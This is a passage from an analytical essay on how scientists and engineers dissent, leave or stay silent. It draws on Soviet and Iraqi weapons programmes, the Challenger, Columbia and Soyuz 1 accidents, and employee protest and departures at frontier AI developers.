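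In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told a meeting of scientists that Soviet tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev lectured him in front of everyone about leaving politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons that he had helped to design. By his own method of estimating deaths, it would eventually kill several hundred thousand people.

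A year later Sakharov tried to stop one of two nearly identical tests, saying that the second would kill people for no technical purpose. He argued with the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, Efim Slavsky, and then telephoned Khrushchev. The test went ahead, and Sakharov wept at his desk.

One private effort may have worked. In 1962 Viktor Adamsky, a theorist in Sakharov's department, suggested reviving an American proposal to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect. Adamsky needed a colleague who could get an appointment with the minister, Slavsky, and Sakharov took the idea to him. Slavsky agreed to pass it on, and the two superpowers and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. Nobody can say how much this contributed, since the Americans and British were already offering a treaty of this kind.

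Sakharov went public in 1968 with *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. The essay warned that nuclear war would be suicide and called for an end to censorship. Typed copies circulated in Moscow, and newspapers in the Netherlands and the United States printed it that July. Slavsky then barred him from Arzamas-16, ending his access to secret work he had done for twenty years without resigning.

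The state's punishment of Andrei Sakharov grew harsher gradually. In 1969 he returned to basic research at an Academy institute, and the next year he helped found a human rights committee. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the authorities would not let him travel to Oslo because he knew state secrets, although he had been away from secret work for seven years. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He stayed there until Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned in December 1986 to say he could come home.

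Yuri Orlov had much less protection than Sakharov. In 1956, as a 31-year-old physicist at a nuclear research institute in Moscow, he called for democracy at a Communist Party meeting there. The institute dismissed him and three others who had spoken, and he had to move to Armenia to find work in physics. Sakharov received only a public scolding for his note to Khrushchev five years later. Orlov later founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in exile. Sakharov had defended the same causes at least as publicly, but the state never put him on trial.

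Because of Sakharov's rank, officials gave him a hearing, delayed punishing him, and finally punished him less severely. But his rank doesn't explain why he used it to protest. Yakov Zeldovich, another bomb designer who was three times a Hero of Socialist Labor, moved into astrophysics in the 1960s and kept out of public protest. His move shows that the most valued designers could sometimes leave weapons work if they did it quietly and remained in the country. We can't tell from his change of field whether he had objections to suppress.

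Soviet scientists faced a demand to speak in support of the state, which has hardly come up in the American cases. In August 1973 forty members of the Academy signed a letter in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, condemning Sakharov's statements. A group of well-known writers followed with their own letter. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa declined to sign the academicians' letter. In Barry's table, an academician who privately sided with Sakharov but stayed in his post and published nothing belongs under quiet compliance, although refusing to sign was a small act of dissent in Moscow that week.

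### Vil Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist who had worked since the 1960s at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. By the late 1980s he ran the department that kept foreign intelligence services from detecting the institute's work, which meant measuring what escaped into the air and water. Probably few people below the institute's leadership had a better view of the whole program.

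In October 1991, two months after a failed coup broke the Communist Party's power, Mirzayanov wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the institute was still developing chemical weapons while the government was negotiating to ban them. The article attracted little attention, but the institute dismissed him. In September 1992 he and Lev Fyodorov, a chemist from outside the program, published a longer account in the weekly *Moscow News*. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month. They questioned Fyodorov too, but only Mirzayanov, who had held a clearance, went on trial.

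The prosecution relied on classified lists of state secrets. Mirzayanov refused to cooperate with a closed trial, and the court jailed him again early in 1994. Foreign scientists and human rights groups campaigned for him, and in March prosecutors dropped the case for lack of a crime. He later moved to the United States, where he published the chemical formulas in a 2008 book.

Mirzayanov had been silent for about a quarter of a century while the Soviet state was strong, and spoke within weeks of its starting to fall apart. That fits any theory in which the risk of punishment discourages voice. But a new law made emigration easier in the same year, so the effects of safer voice and easier exit are as hard to separate as they were in East Germany in 1989. Mirzayanov stayed in Moscow to face the trial, which is slight evidence against the importance of exit. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed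 an institute in the Soviet biological-weapons program, had instead defected to Britain in 1989.

### Two Iraqi scientists

Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar were friends and senior scientists at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center outside Baghdad. On December 4, 1979, the secret police took al-Shahristani from his office. *The Achilles Trap* (Coll, 2024), a history based partly on interviews with participants and captured Iraqi records, attributes the arrest to his contacts with the Dawa Party, an underground Shia movement he had not joined. By his own count, interrogators tortured him for 22 days. They offered to release him if he would accuse Jafar of helping to sabotage reactor parts in France, but he refused.

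Jafar did not know this, but he was taking a risk for al-Shahristani at the same time. Officials at Tuwaitha told him only that the ruling Baath Party had instructed them not to interfere. He wrote to Saddam, vouching for his friend and warning that the imprisonment would harm Iraq's nuclear ambitions. He sent his two sons to school in England, then wrote again. In January 1980 the intelligence service detained him as well. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* states that he was held for complaining. Coll calls this very likely, although Saddam later told Jafar only that he had been concerned for Jafar's safety.

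In June 1980 Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half brother and head of intelligence, told Jafar that the president wanted him to work on a nuclear weapon. Jafar replied that he had no experience in the field. He said little else, by his own account, but decided to cooperate. Guards moved him to a house with a garden by the Tigris, where he began reading about how the Manhattan Project had separated uranium.

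Around the same time, according to Coll, Barzan put the request to al-Shahristani. A Baath court had already sentenced him to life in prison, after his own defense lawyer called him a traitor, and he too was now in a comfortable house with a cook. Like Jafar, he first pleaded ignorance. Barzan told him that a man unwilling to serve his country did not deserve to live. Al-Shahristani agreed that people should serve their country but said that Barzan's request might not serve it. After further approaches, guards returned him to Abu Ghraib prison and solitary confinement.

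Both men had given the same safe excuse, but only al-Shahristani went on to state an objection. He had concluded in the torture rooms that Saddam would use any new weapon on Iraqis before he used it on anyone else. Jafar had heard prisoners screaming, but nobody had beaten him, and he may not have objected to the bomb. When Israel bombed the French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, he was furious and resolved to help create a new nuclear program. In September Saddam received him in the palace and put him in charge of one. Jafar had protested against an arrest, so his later work counts as quiet compliance only if he had doubts about the weapon that he has not described.

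### Where the accounts conflict

Jafar emphasizes Israel's role, dating Iraq's quest for nuclear weapons from Israel's bombing of Osirak, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Scholars partly support him. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Reiter, a political scientist who drew on the accounts of Jafar and three other Iraqi nuclear scientists, writes that Saddam committed more to the effort and moved it underground.

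Neither finding rules out an earlier request that produced only some reading and calculation. But if Coll is right, Jafar agreed to help while he was a prisoner, a year before the raid, and patriotic anger came afterwards. That anger may have turned reluctant consent into enthusiasm, and it is also an easier reason to give in a memoir than fear.

Al-Shahristani's story varies more, even when he is the one telling it.

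- Savill, in *Iraqi scientist delivers testimony of terror*, reports that he resigned because Saddam planned to put the nuclear program to military use, and went to prison as a result.
- In an interview with The Independent, he recalled objecting to Saddam in person in 1979, on the ground that a bomb would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The Philippine Star's *Iraqi dissident saddam has no nukes but* (2003) gives suspicion of sabotage as the reason for his arrest and puts Barzan's request in the following September.
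- His speech accepting a prize in 2012, printed in Iraq Britain Business Council's *Shahristani Honoured At Top Freedoms Awards Ceremony*, places the choice between weapons work and punishment in December 1979 itself.

Savill dates Barzan's visit to the summer of 1981, a few weeks before the war with Iran. The war began in September 1980, so Savill probably meant the summer of 1980, which is close to Coll's date. The accounts of why the scientist was arrested are harder to reconcile. Coll and the Arms Control Association both link the arrest to Dawa, while simpler and more heroic versions say he had already refused weapons work. He may have objected in 1979 and been arrested for something else.

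The accounts that describe Barzan's visit agree that he asked for a bomb and al-Shahristani refused. In Coll's version, the refusal did not put al-Shahristani in prison, but it lost him his best chance of getting out. That is still about as much as anyone in these cases lost by refusing to join a program. The formal game can explain his refusal only if his payoff includes the harm he expected his work to do to other people. He gave much the same reason to Kobayashi (2024), in *Interview with Hussain Al-Shahristani*, shortly after becoming president of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organization that Joseph Rotblat helped to found. He said it was a simple choice between losing one's own freedom or life and causing the death and suffering of hundreds of thousands.

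His refusal did not stop the program, because Jafar could lead it.

### Who gets into the record

We know al-Shahristani's reasons because he escaped. If a guard had caught him, his answer to Barzan might have survived only in a police file, if at all. He told Savill that a young prisoner who brought his food had access to a guard's car, but that he didn't try to escape at first because he saw no way to rescue his family. During the 1991 Gulf War, when the security services were weakened, he drove through four gates, collected his family and fled north, then to Iran.

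Sakharov's memoirs survived partly because he was famous and persistent. KGB agents stole the manuscript more than once while he was in Gorky, and he rewrote the missing parts. He also had a foreign publisher waiting for another copy, which a junior colleague who lost a diary would not have had.

Historians cannot work out what share of scientists dissented from the number of known dissenters, because those who were punished most severely are the least likely to have left an account. If ten scientists refuse to work on a weapon and nine die in prison, historians may hear of one, just as they would if only one had refused. The surviving accounts also make dissent look safer than it was.

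Testimony about the silent majority is also weak. Publishers Weekly's review of *Saddam's Bombmaker*, a memoir by the Iraqi nuclear scientist Khidhir Hamza, quotes his claim that "behind every closed door in Baghdad" was a scientist or official who would like to leave. Hamza himself left in 1994, and his account of his importance in the program has since been discredited. Even if his claim was right, people who wanted to leave Saddam's Iraq did not necessarily object to the bomb.

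Coll's interviews suggest that many of the staff had no such objection, at least after the Israeli raid. Imad Khadduri, who worked at Tuwaitha, recalled that "our vengeance was way up." Scientists also had ordinary reasons to stay. They were exempt from conscription during a war that caused about a million casualties on the two sides, and in May 1981 Saddam gave cars to about twenty of the most senior. Those who kept quiet very likely felt some mix of fear, anger at Israel and relief at avoiding the front.

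Secret police files might help, since informers reported private remarks that people would not have put in a letter, but the files would need careful handling. Al-Shahristani's interrogators wanted him to name Jafar as a traitor, and if he had given way, the file might now falsely record Jafar as a dissenter.

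## Did space engineers speak up more where there was less secrecy?

Bomb scientists worked in secret, depended on one employer and faced deadlines, so it is hard to know which of these kept some of them silent. Comparing the American and Soviet space programs offers a way to separate the causes. By the 1980s NASA, the American civilian space agency, was launching its shuttles on live television. In the 1960s the Soviet Union hid its failed launches and even the names of its chief designers. Engineers in both programs had impatient superiors and deadlines. If secrecy was the main cause of silence, NASA's engineers should have spoken up far more than Soviet engineers did.

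### Warnings about Challenger's seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

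Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters from an unusually cold launch in January 1985 and found jet-black grease between the O-rings that sealed a joint, a sign that gas had got past the first ring. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces his later warnings. On July 22, 1985, he warned that if Thiokol did not fix the seals in time, NASA might give the contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. Nine days later he told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to expect "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint gave way.

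Lund set up a task force, but it got little help. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. He took his complaints about delays to his superiors, but when he came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals, he told only colleagues on the task force. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

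Others treated the damage as routine. Since July 1985 Marshall had formally listed seal damage as a reason not to launch, but Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, waived this restriction before every flight. His superiors in the shuttle program did not know about the restriction. In December Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project at Thiokol, asked Marshall to mark the seal problem as closed, though he noted that a full solution was some time away. One of his staff said Marshall wanted it closed. Within two months McDonald was one of the strongest opponents of the launch.

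### The night before the launch

On January 27 forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C) at the launch site in Florida. Cold hardens rubber, and Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with hardened rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon preparing their case. In an evening teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

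George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and seems to have said that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty.

About ten engineers were in the room in Utah. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, said management would have to decide. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove its boosters were ready, but that night its staff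 had ended up trying to prove they would fail, which nobody could do.

When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly thought he had already done everything he could. He told the commission that he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer, which suggests that respect for their authority kept him quiet at least as much as fear.

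The other engineers' silence is harder to interpret. According to Boisjoly, the original recommendation against launching was unanimous, but only he and Thompson argued at length during the break. Mason said afterwards that some of the silent engineers had supported the launch. Nobody asked them that night, so we can't tell how many had changed their minds and how many still objected but complied.

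McDonald, who was in Florida, argued against the launch during the break and again after the call. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. By his account, he also refused to sign the recommendation, and he later told the Standard-Examiner that refusing was the smartest thing he ever did. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that such a request would have been unusual because McDonald's boss, Joseph Kilminster, signed all such documents. But McDonald and Kilminster took turns representing the company at launches, so someone may well have expected McDonald to sign this time.

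His refusal was a small exit, from one task rather than from the job. It gave him no power over the decision because Thiokol could easily have someone else sign. Kilminster signed and faxed the document to NASA shortly before midnight.

Hirschman's reasoning implies that managers should welcome such a warning, since an explosion would hurt them too. But the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and delay was certain to annoy NASA. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer." Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much effect on him. Still, NASA could take its business elsewhere, as Boisjoly had warned in July, and McDonald had been at Marshall the week before to negotiate a later contract. NASA could therefore credibly threaten exit, but there is no record that the engineers threatened to resign.

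Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the countdown if he had. Marshall's managers did not pass the objections on because they considered the matter settled at their own level, and the engineers in Utah did not go around them. Classification played no part in keeping the objections from the officials.

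### Boisjoly and McDonald after the accident

Thiokol's lawyers advised the company's witnesses to answer the commission with yes or no and volunteer nothing. McDonald told the commission about the teleconference anyway, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly gave a commission member a packet of his memos. Boisjoly wrote in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that managers then kept him away from NASA while telling him he was important to the redesign of the joints. On May 1, 1986, Ed Garrison, the head of Thiokol's aerospace business, rebuked Boisjoly for making the company's problems public. The next day Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission about their new assignments in a closed session, and the commission released the testimony.

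More than 30 senators protested, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Garrison told two senators that the transfers were not a punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. The company's chairman had just made this harder to believe by telling the *Wall Street Journal* that things would be different once the inquiry ended, because Thiokol did not pay people "to wander around the country gossiping with people."

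On May 14 Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution to suspend the company's NASA contracts until someone had established how it had treated the two men. Congress probably did not pass it, although the *Standard-Examiner* reported that it did. The Congressional Record's index entry, *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986), lists the proposal and the speeches about it but no vote. Michigan Public (2021), in an obituary of McDonald, describes only a threat, after which the company relented. Markey threatened Thiokol with the loss of its main customer, as NASA had implicitly done on the night of the teleconference, but this time the threat helped the engineers.

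McDonald's career recovered. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahn Allan McDonald dies* (2021) reports that the company made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. Boisjoly disputed this, writing that McDonald had only got his old job back and that some people who had stayed silent were promoted. Both accounts may be right if McDonald's promotion came later. McDonald stayed with the company until 2001.

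Boisjoly stopped going to work in July 1986 because he could no longer bear the hostility there, and later lived on disability pay of 60 percent of his salary. According to KERA News, he sued Thiokol and NASA without success, and some of his colleagues ostracized him. Congress could force the company to restore his duties but could do little about his coworkers' behavior.

### Rodney Rocha's unsent message

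During the launch of the shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, e-mailed to ask whether anyone had instructed the crew to inspect the wing. He got no reply, according to the news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He and his colleagues also wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, but managers turned down the request.

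Rocha then wrote a much angrier e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's posters telling staff to say so if something was not safe. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On February 1 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

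Investigators rarely find such clear proof of a suppressed objection, because it requires a record written at the time. But Rocha had already asked for photographs and fell silent only after managers turned him down, much as Boisjoly did. The board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces.

The board explained this partly by saying that managers wanted proof that the images were necessary, which engineers could hardly supply without them. As at Thiokol, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger, when normally they would have had to show that it was safe. Members of the team assessing the damage told investigators they had feared ridicule from managers and colleagues if they pressed their concerns. The program's safety staff, whose job was to challenge such decisions, also said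 nothing.

Secrecy did play a minor part. The board found that nobody in charge of the flight had the clearance to know how good the military's images could be. Engineers still asked for the images, and managers refused without being able to judge how useful they would be.

Speaking about it afterwards seems to have been safer for Rocha than for Boisjoly. Rocha still worked at Johnson in 2011, when he presented the episode under his own name at a NASA forum, in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011).

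### Soyuz 1

The Soviet public learned the name of Sergei Korolev, who had built up the country's space program, only when he died in January 1966. His successor, Vasily Mishin, was equally anonymous. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi uses diaries, memoirs and recordings of radio traffic to reconstruct the first crewed flight of their new spacecraft, Soyuz.

Mishin's design bureau had already tried to fly Soyuz three times without a crew. The first spacecraft failed to orient itself for reentry and was lost. The second attempt ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad. The third spacecraft ended up at the bottom of a lake, and searchers who recovered it found a hole in its heat shield. Most of the designers Mishin consulted early in 1967 still recommended putting a cosmonaut on the next flight. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while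 the Americans had flown ten missions in that time. The country's leaders also wanted a success in time for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution.

At least three people objected. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in Mishin's bureau, thought the improved heat shield needed more testing. Two generals, Aleksandr Mrykin of the program's main research institute and Anatoly Kirillov of the launch site, opposed the launch at other stages. All three were outvoted. Siddiqi thinks the lack of encouragement for dissent was perhaps the most important underlying cause of the accident, but he notes that not even the dissenters suspected the parachutes.

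General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, kept his doubts to himself. In March he told the defense industry's supervisors that he and his colleagues had "full confidence" in the flight. On April 14 technical heads reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft that were to dock in orbit. The next day Kamanin wrote in his diary, which The Space Review quotes, that he was not fully confident but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object." Like Lund, he felt uneasy but could not prove that the flight would fail. A few days later every chief designer certified that the equipment was ready.

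Vladimir Komarov took off alone on April 23. One of his solar panels failed to open, and controllers canceled the second launch. He died the next morning when his main parachute jammed and the reserve became tangled. Investigators concluded that the container had squeezed the main parachute too tightly for a smaller parachute to pull it out. The second spacecraft had the same fault, so its crew of three would almost certainly have died as well.

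A much better-known version of these events comes from *Starman*, a book by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. In it the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin and a group of technicians find 203 faults in the spacecraft. Gagarin lists them in a ten-page memo and gives it to a friend in the KGB, Venyamin Russayev, but nobody dares pass it on to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Komarov then accepts certain death so that Gagarin, his backup, will not have to fly.

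The evidence for this story is poor, though if true it would be an almost perfect example of secrecy and fear suppressing a warning. Siddiqi says in OpenMind's *The Hero of Soyuz 1 Between Myth and Reality* that, as far as reliable evidence shows, "Gagarin never complained about the defects on the Soyuz." Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* reports that Robert Krulwich, the radio journalist who popularized the story, later learned that the book's authors may never have met Russayev. Krulwich acknowledged in Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* that his version contained mistakes.

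Siddiqi also doubts the claim that Mishin refused to approve the launch, because Mishin had recommended it. The recordings don't support the stories of Komarov cursing the engineers as he fell, either. In the transcripts he is calm until reentry cuts off the radio, and nobody could have heard him after that. The dissent that historians can document took place in official meetings, where the objectors spoke under their own names and lost the vote.

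### Secrecy before and after an accident

Secrecy made less difference before the launches than popular stories suggest. Soviet engineers could not appeal to the public, but they all had access to the secret information and could argue about it with one another. The Americans could in principle have appealed to outsiders, yet nobody at Thiokol telephoned a senator or a reporter on the night of January 27. Engineers in both countries objected, lost the argument and let the launch go ahead. Deadlines, deference to managers and having to prove danger can explain most of this. Silence therefore does not require clearance rules, although they may still add to it in a weapons laboratory.

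Thiokol's engineers seem to have benefited from being able to talk freely. They agreed on a joint recommendation within an afternoon, which fits Gehlbach's prediction that people use collective voice when organizing is easy. Their managers adopted the recommendation at first and abandoned it only under pressure from NASA. The next stage looks more like Clark, Golder and Golder's game, because managers who expected the engineers to stay in their jobs could safely ignore them.

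Openness mattered much more after the accidents. Four weeks after Challenger exploded, Boisjoly and McDonald testified in public, and members of Congress could respond when their employer punished them. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* listed more than 200 formal interviews and 30,000 documents. The board took many of those interviews in confidence, so the witnesses needed independent investigators more than a public audience.

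After Soyuz 1, the Soviet government waited 12 hours to announce Komarov's death and gave a misleading account of how the parachute had failed. Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official who had pressed for the flight, directed the inquiry. Some engineers privately believed that technicians had left the inside of the parachute containers rough and sticky by baking them without their covers. Siddiqi thinks concern for jobs helped suppress this explanation. The chief designer of the parachutes lost his post in 1968, although the explanation would have cleared his organization. The explanation did not appear in print until the 1990s. NASA, by contrast, had published its report on the January 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, within ten weeks.

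The prospect of a public inquiry did not make NASA's managers more careful beforehand, even when McDonald told them how they would look in front of a board of inquiry. Openness helped the commission only because he and Boisjoly ignored their lawyers' advice.

Three accidents can't establish how much secrecy matters, and the programs differed in other ways too. Soyuz 1 and Challenger were nearly nineteen years apart, and the Soviet Union was a dictatorship that could restrict where its engineers worked and traveled. A state design bureau built Soyuz, while a private contractor built Challenger's boosters. The American arguments are recorded in detail in sworn testimony, but the Soviet ones survive mostly in diaries, memoirs and official histories, so there may have been more Soviet objectors than the three Siddiqi names.

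The silences surrounding all three flights also came to light because people died. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, several times with damaged seals, but no commission asked who had known about the damage until seven people had died. If January 28 had been a warm day, Boisjoly's memos might never have become public.

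## Does the framework predict what employees of frontier AI developers do?

Thiokol's engineers had one large customer and few other places to build booster rockets. Researchers at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more choice because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta compete for the same small group of people. These companies guard their technical secrets, but most of the work needs no security clearance. Some of the researchers believe, as some bomb scientists did, that they are helping to build something that could harm everyone. Their behavior shows what people with that belief do when they can easily find another job.

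Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had already applied Hirschman's idea of voice to AI workers. He took it from the labor economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, who had used it to explain what unions do. Belfield examined campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that AI workers had won concessions because they shared a culture and were hard to replace. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing.

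### What leaving and speaking up cost

Developers pay much of a researcher's income in shares that vest, or become hers, only after she has worked there for a set time. If she leaves early, she loses the unvested shares. Suppose she has $3 million of them and a rival offers her $4 million of its own shares as a replacement. At equal salaries, she would make $1 million more by moving to the rival than by staying. If she left for a university, she would lose the $3 million and probably take a large pay cut. In the formal game between a physicist and her director, the researcher's exit payoff would be positive if she joined the rival and negative if she joined the university.

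Her choice therefore depends on what she objects to. If she dislikes how her employer behaves, she can join a rival she trusts more and may even profit from the move. If she objects to the race between the companies, joining a rival doesn't help, and she has to leave the industry at a financial loss.

An employee who speaks up can lose her job and her unvested shares. Belfield noted that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which can restrict people even after they leave. A dismissed critic can look for work at a rival, which may hesitate to hire someone with a reputation for leaking.

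The companies also depend on their researchers. An essay published by Brookings reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers still receive $5 million or more a year. This dependence may not last. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

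These conditions suggest four predictions:

1. Many people will leave, but often for a rival, so the race will go on as before.
2. Collective threats to leave will work when staff have somewhere to go and the company cannot do without them.
3. People who leave over a harm that would reach everyone will say so publicly, because leaving does not protect them from it.
4. Committed staff will speak up most, as long as doing so seems safe.

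The second prediction comes from the game. The third and fourth owe more to Hirschman's ideas about public evils and loyalty.

### Moving to a rival

Researchers change employers often. In January 2026, three founding members of Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several later moves. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said the role was affecting her health. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

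Few of these moves seem to be exit in Hirschman's sense. Axios reports that some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public, and that others wanted more influence over what their employer built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worried that recruits were coming for the money instead of the mission.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, is a clearer case. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He joined Anthropic later that month. Because he objected to OpenAI's priorities, a rival with different priorities suited him.

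Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements that were partly about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure added a competitor, which suggests that the first prediction is too mild. Exit to a rival can intensify a race. It may also give a more careful company more of the talent, which is how many at Anthropic would defend it. Nobody can observe what the race would have looked like if they had stayed.

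### Threatening to leave together

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board stepped down and Altman returned. Kerr (2023), in *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave over CEO Sam Altman's firing*, said on NPR that Silicon Valley had never really seen such a revolt. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back within days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left.

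The threat met both of the game's conditions. The staff had somewhere to go, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had said it would hire everyone who left. If they had gone, the board would have been in charge of a company with almost no employees. But nobody knows how many would have left. Many employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned deal that would have let them sell some of their shares.

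OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive, not to slow or redirect the company's work. Six months later, according to Fortune (2024), several prominent insiders had quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles. The episode shows that employees could defeat the board when nearly all of them agreed, but it is much weaker evidence of what a minority worried about safety could achieve.

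Google's employees had won a narrower dispute in 2018. About 3,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the American military, and within about two months Google said it would not renew it. Belfield credited such successes partly to the shortage of AI specialists.

Later campaigns seem to have achieved less. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153, including 33 anonymous leaks, 33 petitions or similar internal protests, and 25 lawsuits. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla argues that the companies adapted by retaliating more and by signing contracts that they could not cancel under pressure from staff. Such contracts weaken the threat of exit because they make it harder for the company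 to give in. But his counts depend on what newspapers covered, and they include disputes about pay and discrimination as well as about how technology is used.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse too, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people signed while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Because the letter did not threaten a walkout, it did not test the prediction.

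A lone employee who mentions leaving may be fired. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, one of the three who returned to OpenAI, told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and she dismissed him that Wednesday, according to a memo by Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him. Murati reportedly told her staff that the reason was "unethical conduct." The game leaves out dismissal as a response, as it does the loss of a clearance.

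### Leaving in protest

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise never to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million of vested shares by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public.

Those terms discouraged protest resignation much more than silent exit, because Kokotajlo could have left quietly and kept everything. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers gave few details of what worried them. The agreements might explain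 that, or the signers might have had nothing more specific to report.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October largely to speak more freely. He had led a team on preparing for very advanced AI, and wrote that the company had placed tighter limits on what he could publish. Another reason, quoted in Fortune (2024), was that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. For him, leaving made voice freer and more believable, much as Hirschman imagined for people who resign to fight from outside.

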